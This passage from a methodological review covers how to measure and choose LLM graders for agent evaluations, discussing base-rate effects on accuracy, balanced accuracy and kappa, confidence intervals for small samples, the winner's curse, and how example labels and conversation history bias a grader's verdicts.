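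Which grader is better depends on what the developer needs. A preserves 61% of a true difference between two models, and B preserves 49%. But on this set A gives a violation rate of 19.6%, while B gives 11.6%, which is much closer to the true 8.3%. A high J makes differences between models clearer, but it doesn't make each model's reported rate more accurate. Developers who know a grader's error rates can correct the reported rate, but many publish it uncorrected.

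Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. In each one, they created five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three graders with randomly drawn recall and false-accept rates. The best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then scored the graders on a separate labelled set and checked whether each measure picked the best one:

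| Measure used to choose | Picked the best grader | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| F1 averaged over both classes | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Accuracy was still fairly useful, since choosing at random would have succeeded a third of the time. But accuracy's disadvantage grew as violations became rarer. When violations made up between 0.5% and 5% of the labelled set, the loss from choosing by accuracy was more than twice as large as on a roughly balanced set. The main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled cases, but the appendix gives 2,000 for each.

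The simulation is probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. It drew recall and the false-accept rate independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated graders were worse than chance. Real candidates usually perform better and differ less from one another. The simulation also gave each grader the same error rates on every model, the condition under which J should work best.

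Balanced accuracy is unaffected by the base rate only as long as recall and specificity stay fixed, a condition that Collot and colleagues list among their limitations. Both can change substantially with the agent whose work is being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could have been due to chance.

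### Which mistakes matter more

Because balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally, each case in the smaller group counts for more. In the example with 83 violations, switching from grader B to grader A catches 16 more violations but adds 64 false alarms. The switch still raises balanced accuracy, because one missed violation lowers the score as much as about eleven false alarms, the ratio of 917 non-violations to 83 violations.

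Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that people who use J adopt a relative weighting of the two kinds of error without choosing it. For an agent grader, J treats rejecting one success as equal to (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate mistaken passes. That is 19 mistaken passes when 5% of attempts succeed, 4 at 20%, 1 at 50% and a quarter at 80%. Smits shows that the two errors count equally only when the base rate is 50%, although Youden wrote that his index treats them as equally undesirable. Harder tasks lower the base rate and so change the weighting, but they are unlikely to change how bad a developer considers each error.

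When the two errors are equally harmful, and the validation set has the same base rate as the attempts the grader will face in use, accuracy is the right measure because it reflects how often the grader will be wrong in use. Smits gives an invented example of a medical test with three possible thresholds. If the errors are equally harmful, the strictest threshold is best when 25% of patients have the disease and the middle one is best when 75% do, but J is highest at the middle threshold in both cases.

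By this standard, the always-no grader really is better at a base rate of 5%, because it makes 50 errors per 1,000 attempts and the invented grader makes 115. A developer who finds this absurd must think that missing a success is worse than passing a failure. The invented grader catches 30 successes that the always-no grader misses, but it also passes 95 failures, so it is the better choice if missing a success is more than about 3.2 times as bad as passing a failure. Balanced accuracy also ranks it higher, but does so by weighting a missed success 19 times as heavily as a passed failure.

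The measure matters even more when a developer uses it to set the acceptance threshold. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping groups and looked for the threshold that maximised each measure. They used two variants of F1, one that favours recall and one that favours precision, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and labels. As positives became rarer, recall at the best threshold fell under all three:

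| Measure maximised | Recall with 30% positives | Recall with 1% positives |
|---|---|---|
| F1 variant favouring recall | 87% | 43% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 77% | 32% |
| F1 variant favouring precision | 61% | 18% |

Holzmann and Klar show mathematically that F1 and kappa also favour stricter graders when successes are rare. Replacing accuracy with one of these measures may therefore still leave a developer with a strict grader. Balanced accuracy avoids this because its best threshold stays the same however rare successes become. Holzmann and Klar consider that a drawback too, because ignoring rarity when setting a threshold is typically undesirable. They propose modified measures with a setting that controls how far the threshold may move.

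### When accepted attempts must be sound

For some uses, mistaken passes are the most harmful errors. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders of web agents, uses precision as its main measure because a mistaken pass can put a failed attempt into an agent's training data. Its GPT-4o mini grader had its highest precision, 64.5%, when given screenshots of the web pages. When given a text outline of each page instead, it had its highest recall and F1, but its precision was 61.5%.

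Another example from Collot and colleagues shows that balanced accuracy can give a higher score to the grader less suited to this purpose. In a set of 1,000 cases with 200 positives, one grader accepts 50 positives and 20 negatives, while a stricter one accepts 40 positives and no negatives. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 61% to 60%. If these cases were attempts for training an agent, the first grader would supply ten more good examples but also twenty bad ones.

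If a grader produces scores, its developer can calculate precision and recall at every threshold and plot one against the other. This precision-recall curve shows how many successes the grader can find before its passes become unreliable. The main alternative is the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-accept rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC curves can mislead on skewed sets because people misread specificity. At a base rate of 5%, the invented grader had a precision of only 24% despite its seemingly reassuring specificity of 90%.

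The drawback is that a precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of successes in the set. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* shows this by including every negative case three times. The ROC curve stayed the same, but the precision-recall curve got worse. For the invented grader, tripling the failures in a balanced set would lower precision from 86% to 67% without changing any verdict. A precision-recall curve from a balanced validation set will therefore look too good if most attempts fail in use.

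McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that a skewed set is not in itself a reason to prefer the precision-recall curve. They studied the area under each curve, which developers often use as a one-number summary. Fixing any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring cases raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair has high scores. This extra weight on high scores is useful when false positives are especially harmful and only the top-scoring cases will be accepted, whatever the base rate. It can also favour improvement on groups where positives are common over improvement on groups where they are rare. On a benchmark with easy and hard tasks, this could favour a grader that had improved only on the easy ones.

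### The dispute over kappa

Cohen's kappa is meant to discount agreement that comes from a skewed base rate. The University of York's statistics handout *Cohen's Kappa* compares two observers who each agree with a third on 80 of 100 cases. The first agrees with the third on ten of the twenty cases the third marked "yes" and has a kappa of 0.37. The second always answers "no" and has a kappa of zero.

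But kappa can also be low when two raters agree on almost everything. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 (88%). Nearly all the eyes were healthy enough for the dog to breed, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to split the agreed verdicts evenly, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several graders to confirm failures in language models, warns that it affects pass-or-fail verdicts whenever one outcome dominates.

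Researchers who test graders have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement and two substitutes for kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also expected mostly negative verdicts, but chose kappa over F1 on the grounds that kappa works well with imbalanced data.

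The substitutes also have a serious flaw, because they can score a grader that never looks at an attempt above one that does. PABAK is twice the agreement minus one, so it ranks graders exactly as accuracy does. AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces chance agreement with 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' shares of positive verdicts. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that this quantity is the disagreement expected by chance, and that AC1 can approach 1 when two raters' verdicts are unrelated. At a base rate of 5%, the always-no grader gets a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95, while the invented grader gets 0.77 and 0.86.

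Vach and Gerke argue that kappa is meant to fall at extreme base rates, because high agreement is easier to reach there. This is a good reason to use kappa to check whether agreement on one set exceeds what the skew alone would produce, but it doesn't make values from different sets comparable. The invented grader's kappa drops from 0.50 to 0.29 when the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, which would move it from "moderate" to "fair" on a widely used scale. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on positive and negative cases alongside kappa. For the left eyes, those figures were 94% for dogs fit to breed and 22% for dogs that were not, so the vets did have trouble agreeing on the rare cases.

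Skew also cannot explain every low kappa. Holzmann and Klar show that kappa equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and on how often the grader says yes:

kappa = J × 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The factor is positive whenever the set contains both outcomes, so a rare outcome can shrink kappa towards zero but cannot make it negative. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports that Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. It attributes the negative values largely to the paradox. But the formula gives a negative kappa only when the grader flags a smaller share of the responses that people marked as violations than of the other responses. A few errors can cause this. If a grader misses the only 2 violations in 100 responses and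 flags one harmless response, agreement is 97% and kappa is −0.01.

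## What a handful of successes can show

The invented grader's recall and specificity were known exactly, but developers of real graders have to estimate both from labelled attempts. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluations based on model graders typically report a score without a confidence interval. When a set contains few successes, the estimate of recall can be almost useless, yet developers use such sets to revise graders and choose between them.

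### The values of recall that fit the data

Failed attempts provide no information about recall, so a set of 1,000 with two successes measures it no better than a set of ten with two successes, although the larger set gives a very good estimate of specificity. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same point about text classifiers. The sample size for recall is the number of cases that people labelled positive. For precision, it is the number of cases that the classifier marks as positive, so there is also little evidence about the precision of a strict grader. The v2 grader from Bhonsle and colleagues passed only one of the ten GAIA attempts, so its precision of zero is based on one verdict.

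A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes each possible value of recall and calculates how often a grader with that recall would do as badly as the observed result or worse. If this would happen less than 2.5% of the time, the method rules out that value as too high. It rules out values that are too low by calculating how often a grader would do as well as the observed result or better. The remaining values form a 95% interval, and intervals made this way contain the true recall in at least 95% of repeated samples.

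Take a grader that rejected both of two successes. With a true recall of 90%, it would do this only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so 90% drops out. With a true recall of 70%, it would do so 9% of the time, so 70% stays. The cut-off is at about 84%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which concerns comparisons between language models, gives the general formula for a result of zero in n independent cases:

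upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If the grader had accepted both successes, the interval would run from 16% to 100%. This overlaps the interval for a grader that accepted neither between 16% and 84%, so the two graders could easily have the same recall. Version v3 accepted 14 of 21 successes on the later GAIA set, which gives an interval of 43% to 85%. That is still wide, but it rules out a grader that almost never recognises a success.

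The apparent rise in recall from zero to 67% between v2 and v3 is weak evidence of improvement, because a grader with a true recall of 67% would reject both successes in a set of two 11% of the time.

It might seem that Bhonsle and colleagues had more data than this, since all six GPT-4o versions rejected both successes. Counting every verdict would give zero of twelve and an upper limit of 26%. But these were the same two attempts each time, and the versions shared a model and much of their design. Anglin recommends a standard correction for related cases, which divides the sample size by the design effect:

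design effect = 1 + ρ × (cases per group − 1)

Here ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each success forms a group of six identical verdicts, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 6, and the twelve verdicts count as two independent ones.

The same problem arises when a developer runs an agent several times on each task to collect more successes. Suppose ten successes come from two tasks, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, and the ten successes provide little more information than three independent ones.

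### Error bars for small evaluations

The usual textbook confidence interval is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. The interval fails most obviously when the observed share is 0% or 100%, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. For a grader that rejected both successes, the interval would be 0% to 0%, implying certainty that the grader never accepts a success.

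Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, also performed badly. It also cannot estimate the uncertainty in a result of zero of two, because every resample contains two rejections.

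They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval is a corrected version of the textbook one that pulls the estimate towards 50%. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates on the data. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. These are the 95% intervals for recall under each method:

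| Method | 0 of 2 accepted | 2 of 2 accepted | 14 of 21 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0–0% | 100–100% | 47–87% |
| Exact | 0–84% | 16–100% | 43–85% |
| Wilson | 0–66% | 34–100% | 45–83% |
| Bayesian | 1–71% | 29–99% | 45–83% |

The choice among the last three makes little practical difference, because all of them leave most values of recall possible after two successes and they nearly agree after 21.

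Anglin's simulations had similar results. When performance was high and there were fewer than 50 relevant cases, textbook intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. There is no simple formula for an F1 interval, so Anglin recommends a bootstrap with one extra case added to each of the four counts. Without that addition, bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage in samples of 30 to 100 cases with 10% positives.

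Some researchers prefer to report nothing when the numbers are this small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, which would exclude the first GAIA set. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a 2026 study of robot failures, leaves one dataset out of an analysis by type of failure because the smallest types had only 6 to 16 cases. A single case would have changed the accuracy for such a type by several points. With two successes, changing the verdict on one of them changes recall by 50 points and balanced accuracy by 25.

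Anglin also calculates how many cases a given precision requires. The next table shows how many attempts a developer would need to label, on average, to get a 95% interval of at most ten points either side. Each number is Anglin's figure divided by the base rate.

| Expected recall | Successes needed | Attempts at a 50% base rate | At 20% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 156 | 390 | 1,560 |
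| 80% | 61 | 122 | 305 | 1,220 |
| 90% | 40 | 80 | 200 | 800 |

Halving the margin of error to five points roughly quadruples the number of successes needed. At an expected recall of 80%, the number rises from 61 to 245.

### How often a random sample is skewed

Bhonsle and colleagues attribute the imbalance in their first sets to random sampling. If an agent succeeds on half of all tasks, a random sample of ten will contain two or fewer successes 5.5% of the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten outcomes, one has no success, ten have one and 45 have two, which makes 56. The result is much more common with weaker agents:

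| Agent's true success rate | Two or fewer successes in ten | No successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 38% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 68% | 11% |

An agent that succeeds half the time can get two successes in ten, but this result is more typical of an agent that succeeds less often. The exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is 3% to 56%.

Larger samples are very unlikely to be severely skewed by chance. With 42 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, eight or fewer successes would occur about once in 29,000 samples. If the agent really is weak, a larger sample will still contain mostly failures, but it will provide more successes.

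The same randomness affects the labelled samples that developers use to estimate a grader's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the numbers of positive and negative cases in such a sample depend on both chance and the base rate. Its simulations include samples of about 20 labels and a base rate as low as 10%. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain two successes on average, but 12% of such samples would contain none and could not be used to estimate recall.

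### What a developer can learn from two successes

On a set with two successes in ten tasks, raising a grader's recall from zero to perfect adds 20 points of accuracy, while raising its specificity from zero to perfect adds 80. A developer who revises a lenient grader to improve accuracy therefore has much more to gain from rejecting failures than from accepting successes. This reverses once the grader is strict. Two of v2's three errors on the GAIA set were rejected successes, so by then fixing recall would have raised accuracy more than fixing specificity.

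Reading the grader's errors is also less informative when there are few successes. The set can contain at most two wrongly rejected successes, but up to eight wrongly accepted failures. Suppose one flaw makes a grader reject a quarter of successes and another makes it accept a quarter of failures. The first flaw has a 44% chance of appearing at least once among two successes, while the second has a 90% chance among eight failures. The developer will probably notice the leniency but may well miss the strictness. With 21 successes, the first flaw would almost certainly appear.

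Fixing a visible mistake can also introduce errors that the set does not reveal. A new condition in the grading prompt might correct two mistaken passes but also cause the grader to reject one success in five. Both of the available successes would still pass 64% of the time, so the developer would usually see only an improvement.

### Choosing between versions on the same ten cases

Small sets make it hard to tell which version of a grader is better, and sets with few successes favour strict versions. On ten attempts with two successes, the invented grader with 60% recall and 90% specificity would be more accurate than the always-no grader 50% of the time, equally accurate 31% of the time and less accurate 19% of the time. With five successes in ten attempts, it would be more accurate 94% of the time. A developer using the set with two successes could easily discard a useful grader in favour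 of one that rejects everything.

Balanced accuracy removes the always-no grader's advantage, but with so few successes it is very noisy. On the set with two successes, the invented grader's balanced accuracy would have a standard error of 18 points, compared with 11 for its accuracy. Most of the noise in balanced accuracy comes from the grader's verdicts on the two successes.

A good result may also be luck. Version v1d on Qwen had the best balanced accuracy on the first GAIA set because the four attempts it passed included both successes. A grader that passed four attempts at random would include both successes 13% of the time.

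Testing many versions makes a lucky result more likely, so the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose nine versions all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. On ten cases, the highest-scoring one would score 90% on average, and a developer who kept it would believe that accuracy had risen by 20 points. Real versions make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect.

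Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposed four new versions of an instruction, scored them on a fixed set of cases and kept the best if it beat the current one. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 cases not used in the selection.

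With 16 selection cases, the final score on those cases was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen cases, depending on the task and model. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most proposals after the first were harmful, but a small set often could not show this.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that optimise prompts automatically. When GEPA started from an instruction that was already good and had 16 validation cases, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks tested, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The clearest benefit of a larger validation set was a more accurate score, as it did not always produce a better final instruction. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably help either.

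Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unseen cases removed the average overstatement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Many grader developers skip this kind of check. Arawjo finds that tools for building model graders rarely separate the cases used to adjust the grader from those used to validate it.

The winner's curse exaggerates the score of whichever version wins, whether strict or lenient. The bias toward strictness comes from using accuracy to choose between versions on a skewed set. There is little direct evidence of the two effects acting together on graders. Hu and Tang optimised instructions for classification and mathematics, and Collot and colleagues simulated a choice between finished graders. No published experiment seems to have revised the same grader, or tuned its threshold, on both a skewed set and a balanced one and then compared the results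 on new attempts.

Collot and colleagues varied the number of labelled cases in their simulation from 25 to 51,000. More labels improved the choice of grader under every measure, but the benefit levelled off after about 1,000 to 2,000. Balanced accuracy was the best measure for choosing a grader at every size they tried. Its advantage at 25 labels may not hold for a set with two successes, because the simulated graders differed so widely.

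### Choosing an acceptance threshold

The pull towards strictness is easiest to see when a developer adjusts only the acceptance threshold. Suppose the invented grader scores each attempt from 0 to 1 and passes everything above 0.6, which gives it 60% recall and 90% specificity. The table shows how 1,000 attempts would be spread across the scores at two base rates. The grader is the same in both cases. For instance, 30% of successes and 1% of failures score above 0.8 at either base rate.

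| Score | Successes and failures at a 20% base rate | More accurate verdict | Successes and failures at a 50% base rate | More accurate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60 and 8 | Pass | 150 and 5 | Pass |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 and 72 | Fail | 150 and 45 | Pass |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 and 160 | Fail | 125 and 100 | Pass |
| Below 0.4 | 30 and 560 | Fail | 75 and 350 | Fail |

To maximise accuracy, the developer should pass a group of attempts whenever more than half of them succeeded. Attempts scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 qualify at a base rate of 50% but not at 20%, where failures outnumber successes four to one overall. A score justifies a pass only if it is at least (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate times as common among successes as among failures. That ratio is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 4 at 20%.

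The best threshold is therefore 0.8 at a base rate of 20% and 0.4 at 50%:

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 99% | **85.2%** | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 70% | 73.0% | **77.5%** |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Each threshold is reasonable at its own base rate if the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

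Problems arise when the validation set has a different success rate from the attempts the grader will judge in use. If the developer tunes the threshold on a set where 20% of attempts succeed, and the agent later succeeds half the time, the grader accepts only 30% of the successes and reports a success rate of 15.5%. In the opposite case, a threshold of 0.4, tuned on a balanced set, gives 73% accuracy when one attempt in five succeeds, whereas rejecting every attempt would give 80%. The grader then reports a success rate of 41%.

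Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which in this example is 0.4 at any base rate. They add that the labels used to choose the threshold should be separate from those used to evaluate the grader. Even then, a developer with only two successes would set the threshold largely by the scores those two attempts happened to receive.

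## Experiments on the mix of cases a grader sees

If a grader can see other cases while it judges, the mix of those cases might also affect its verdicts, even if no one tunes it. Researchers have tested this by changing the surrounding cases while keeping the graded work identical.

### Labelled examples in the grading prompt

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied the mix of verdicts among the examples in a grader's prompt. A video model answered questions about clips from two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, never saw the clips. It compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a verdict of Yes or No. Its prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts, and the researchers swapped in different sets of four so that one, two or three of the verdicts were Yes. The answers to be graded stayed exactly the same.

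Two annotators, who could not see the grader's verdicts, labelled 200 answers from each collection. They agreed on about 85% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. Recall and specificity follow from the error counts in the paper:

| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | Recall | Specificity | MSVD-QA: accepted | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 64.0% | 76% | 58% |
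| 2 Yes, 2 No (one set) | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 61.5% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (another set) | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 66.0% | 79% | 56% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 83.0% | 90% | 29% |
| Human labels | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

When the examples were mostly positive, the grader's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Most of its errors were false acceptances. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

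Giving the grader mostly negative examples had almost no effect. Its acceptance rate was 1.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 0.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. This is the most relevant result for evaluation sets with few successes, because examples drawn from them would be mostly failures. If such examples made the grader stricter, its recall should have fallen, but on NExT-QA its recall was higher than with either balanced set of examples.

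### Why the effect might run in one direction

The grader computes a score for the word "Yes" and a score for the word "No", and gives the higher-scoring word as its verdict. Ahmad and colleagues propose that Yes examples raise the Yes score. They think the grader is already slightly biased towards Yes, as other studies have found graders to be. Extra Yes examples would then turn many borderline rejections into passes, while extra No examples would first have to offset the existing bias.

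The results do not clearly show such a lean. With balanced examples, the grader accepted less often than humans did in three of four cases. The asymmetry could also arise without a lean, if many of the grader's rejections were close calls and few of its passes were. The grader's scores would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not record them.

The experiment also had only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the mostly positive set differed from the others in its question types as well as its verdicts. It had one question about causes, two about timing and one asking for a description, while the other sets had two about causes and one of each other type. Ahmad and colleagues reply that measured accuracy varies by only about nine points between these types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. But that comparison shows how hard each type is to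 answer, and even an easy type could have a large influence when it appears as an example.

They also ran the system with a single example. When the example's verdict was Yes rather than No, acceptance was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. But this compares only two Yes examples with two No examples, and changing the example could shift acceptance on NExT-QA by up to 18 points. The video model also saw the examples, so the answers may have changed along with the verdicts.

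At most three in four of the examples in the experiment were failures, so a more extreme shortage of positive examples might still make a grader strict. If a developer draws four examples at random from a large set in which 20% of attempts succeeded, all four will be failures 41% of the time. The experiment also used one small grader, which agreed poorly with people whichever examples it was given (kappa between 0.17 and 0.36).

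### Majority-label bias in older and newer models

Earlier studies found that the labels in a prompt can influence a language model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often among the examples in its prompt, which they called majority label bias. It also favoured answers that appeared near the end. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels among the examples mattered more than whether each label was correct. These studies concerned models that sort text into categories, and the bias they describe could favour any label, including "no".

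*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a task closer to grading. The models decided 65 refund, warranty and similar requests under written rules, and were shown three past cases with each request. Each past case was a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. In a past case that deserved approval, there was no hot water at all, while in one that deserved denial, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side.

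The researchers could change the recorded decisions without touching the facts. These are the approval rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved 51.5% of the requests when it saw no past cases:

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

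Unlike the Llama grader, DeepSeek responded strongly to negative labels, so the one-directional pattern does not hold for all models. Compared with showing no decisions, "deny" labels lowered DeepSeek's approval by about 27 points, and "approve" labels raised it by about 12. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 39 points on average.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved fewer requests if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. For example, when a past case involved a guest with no hot water at all, it treated having only ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

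In a grading prompt, the example labels are usually correct, so these two influences compete. DeepSeek approved 32.1% of requests when the prompt included three correctly denied cases and 40.0% when it included three correctly approved ones. The skew towards denial made it stricter by about 8 percentage points, rather than 39.

Other models responded less to the labels. The average effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues detected no shift towards the labels in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with another set of near-copies Sol shifted 8 points away from them. The facts of the neighbouring cases still affected all six of these models, whose approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower beside unlabelled cases that deserved approval.

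The label effect also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request. For DeepSeek, the effect fell from about 40 points to 6, which could have been chance, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Examples in a grading prompt often come from different tasks, so their labels may have a much smaller effect than the largest ones measured. A grader that retrieves past verdicts on similar attempts would be more susceptible to the label effect.

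Instructions only partly reduced the label effect. In a separate run, the effect was 39 points without a warning, 29 when the prompt told DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions, and 22 when it said that past decisions might be wrong. DeepSeek had been undecided on the requests used, and the labels would probably have less influence on its grading of a clear success or failure.

### Several attempts in one prompt or conversation

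Even without labelled examples, earlier attempts might influence a grader when a developer saves money by putting many into one prompt.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave models batches of documents to score from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch had two versions, which opened with four or eight documents that people had rated 3 in one version and 0 in the other. The same documents, all rated 2, followed in both. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally scored these later documents lower after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. In the shortest batches, GPT-4 did so on nine of the ten search topics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored them lower only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it tended slightly to score them higher.

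If the same contrast affects graders, a run of failed attempts would make the next attempt look better. But a grader that judges several attempts in one conversation also sees its earlier verdicts, which may lead it to judge the next attempt more harshly.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested conversations of this kind with 12 models. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. In the skewed conversations, either 90% of the earlier verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no".

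Temkit reports that the history moved verdicts towards the more common answer in it by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large on items where a model's verdicts had varied without a history. Histories of mostly "no" answers had about 1.5 times the effect of histories of mostly "yes" answers, and even a balanced history moved models towards "no". A history of five items had as much effect as a history of fifty.

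The direction and size of this effect are somewhat uncertain. Temkit defines a positive bias score as a shift towards the history, but the reported average is negative and the text still describes a shift towards the history. About 7% of the replies could not be read as a yes or a no. Depending on what those replies would have been, the effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the reported size.

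The developer could also easily mistake a five-point shift for an improvement. Suppose it lowered the invented grader's recall from 60% to 55% and raised its specificity from 90% to 95%. On a set where 20% of attempts succeeded, accuracy would rise from 84% to 87%. The developer can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each attempt, as Temkit recommends.

### When people search for something rare

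People supply many of the reference labels, and they remember earlier cases even if the developer doesn't want them to. For decades, psychologists have studied how human judgments change with how often a target appears, often with airport security and cancer screening in mind.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments found it with letters, simulated baggage scans and medical images, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

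Extremely rare targets can be even easier to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible causes of the misses. People might become worse at telling targets from other things, or they might require more evidence before answering "present". When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably.

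The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons could not be included because they lacked the necessary data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, one of the exceptions, found no increase in misses for rare abnormalities, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

### When rare categories widen

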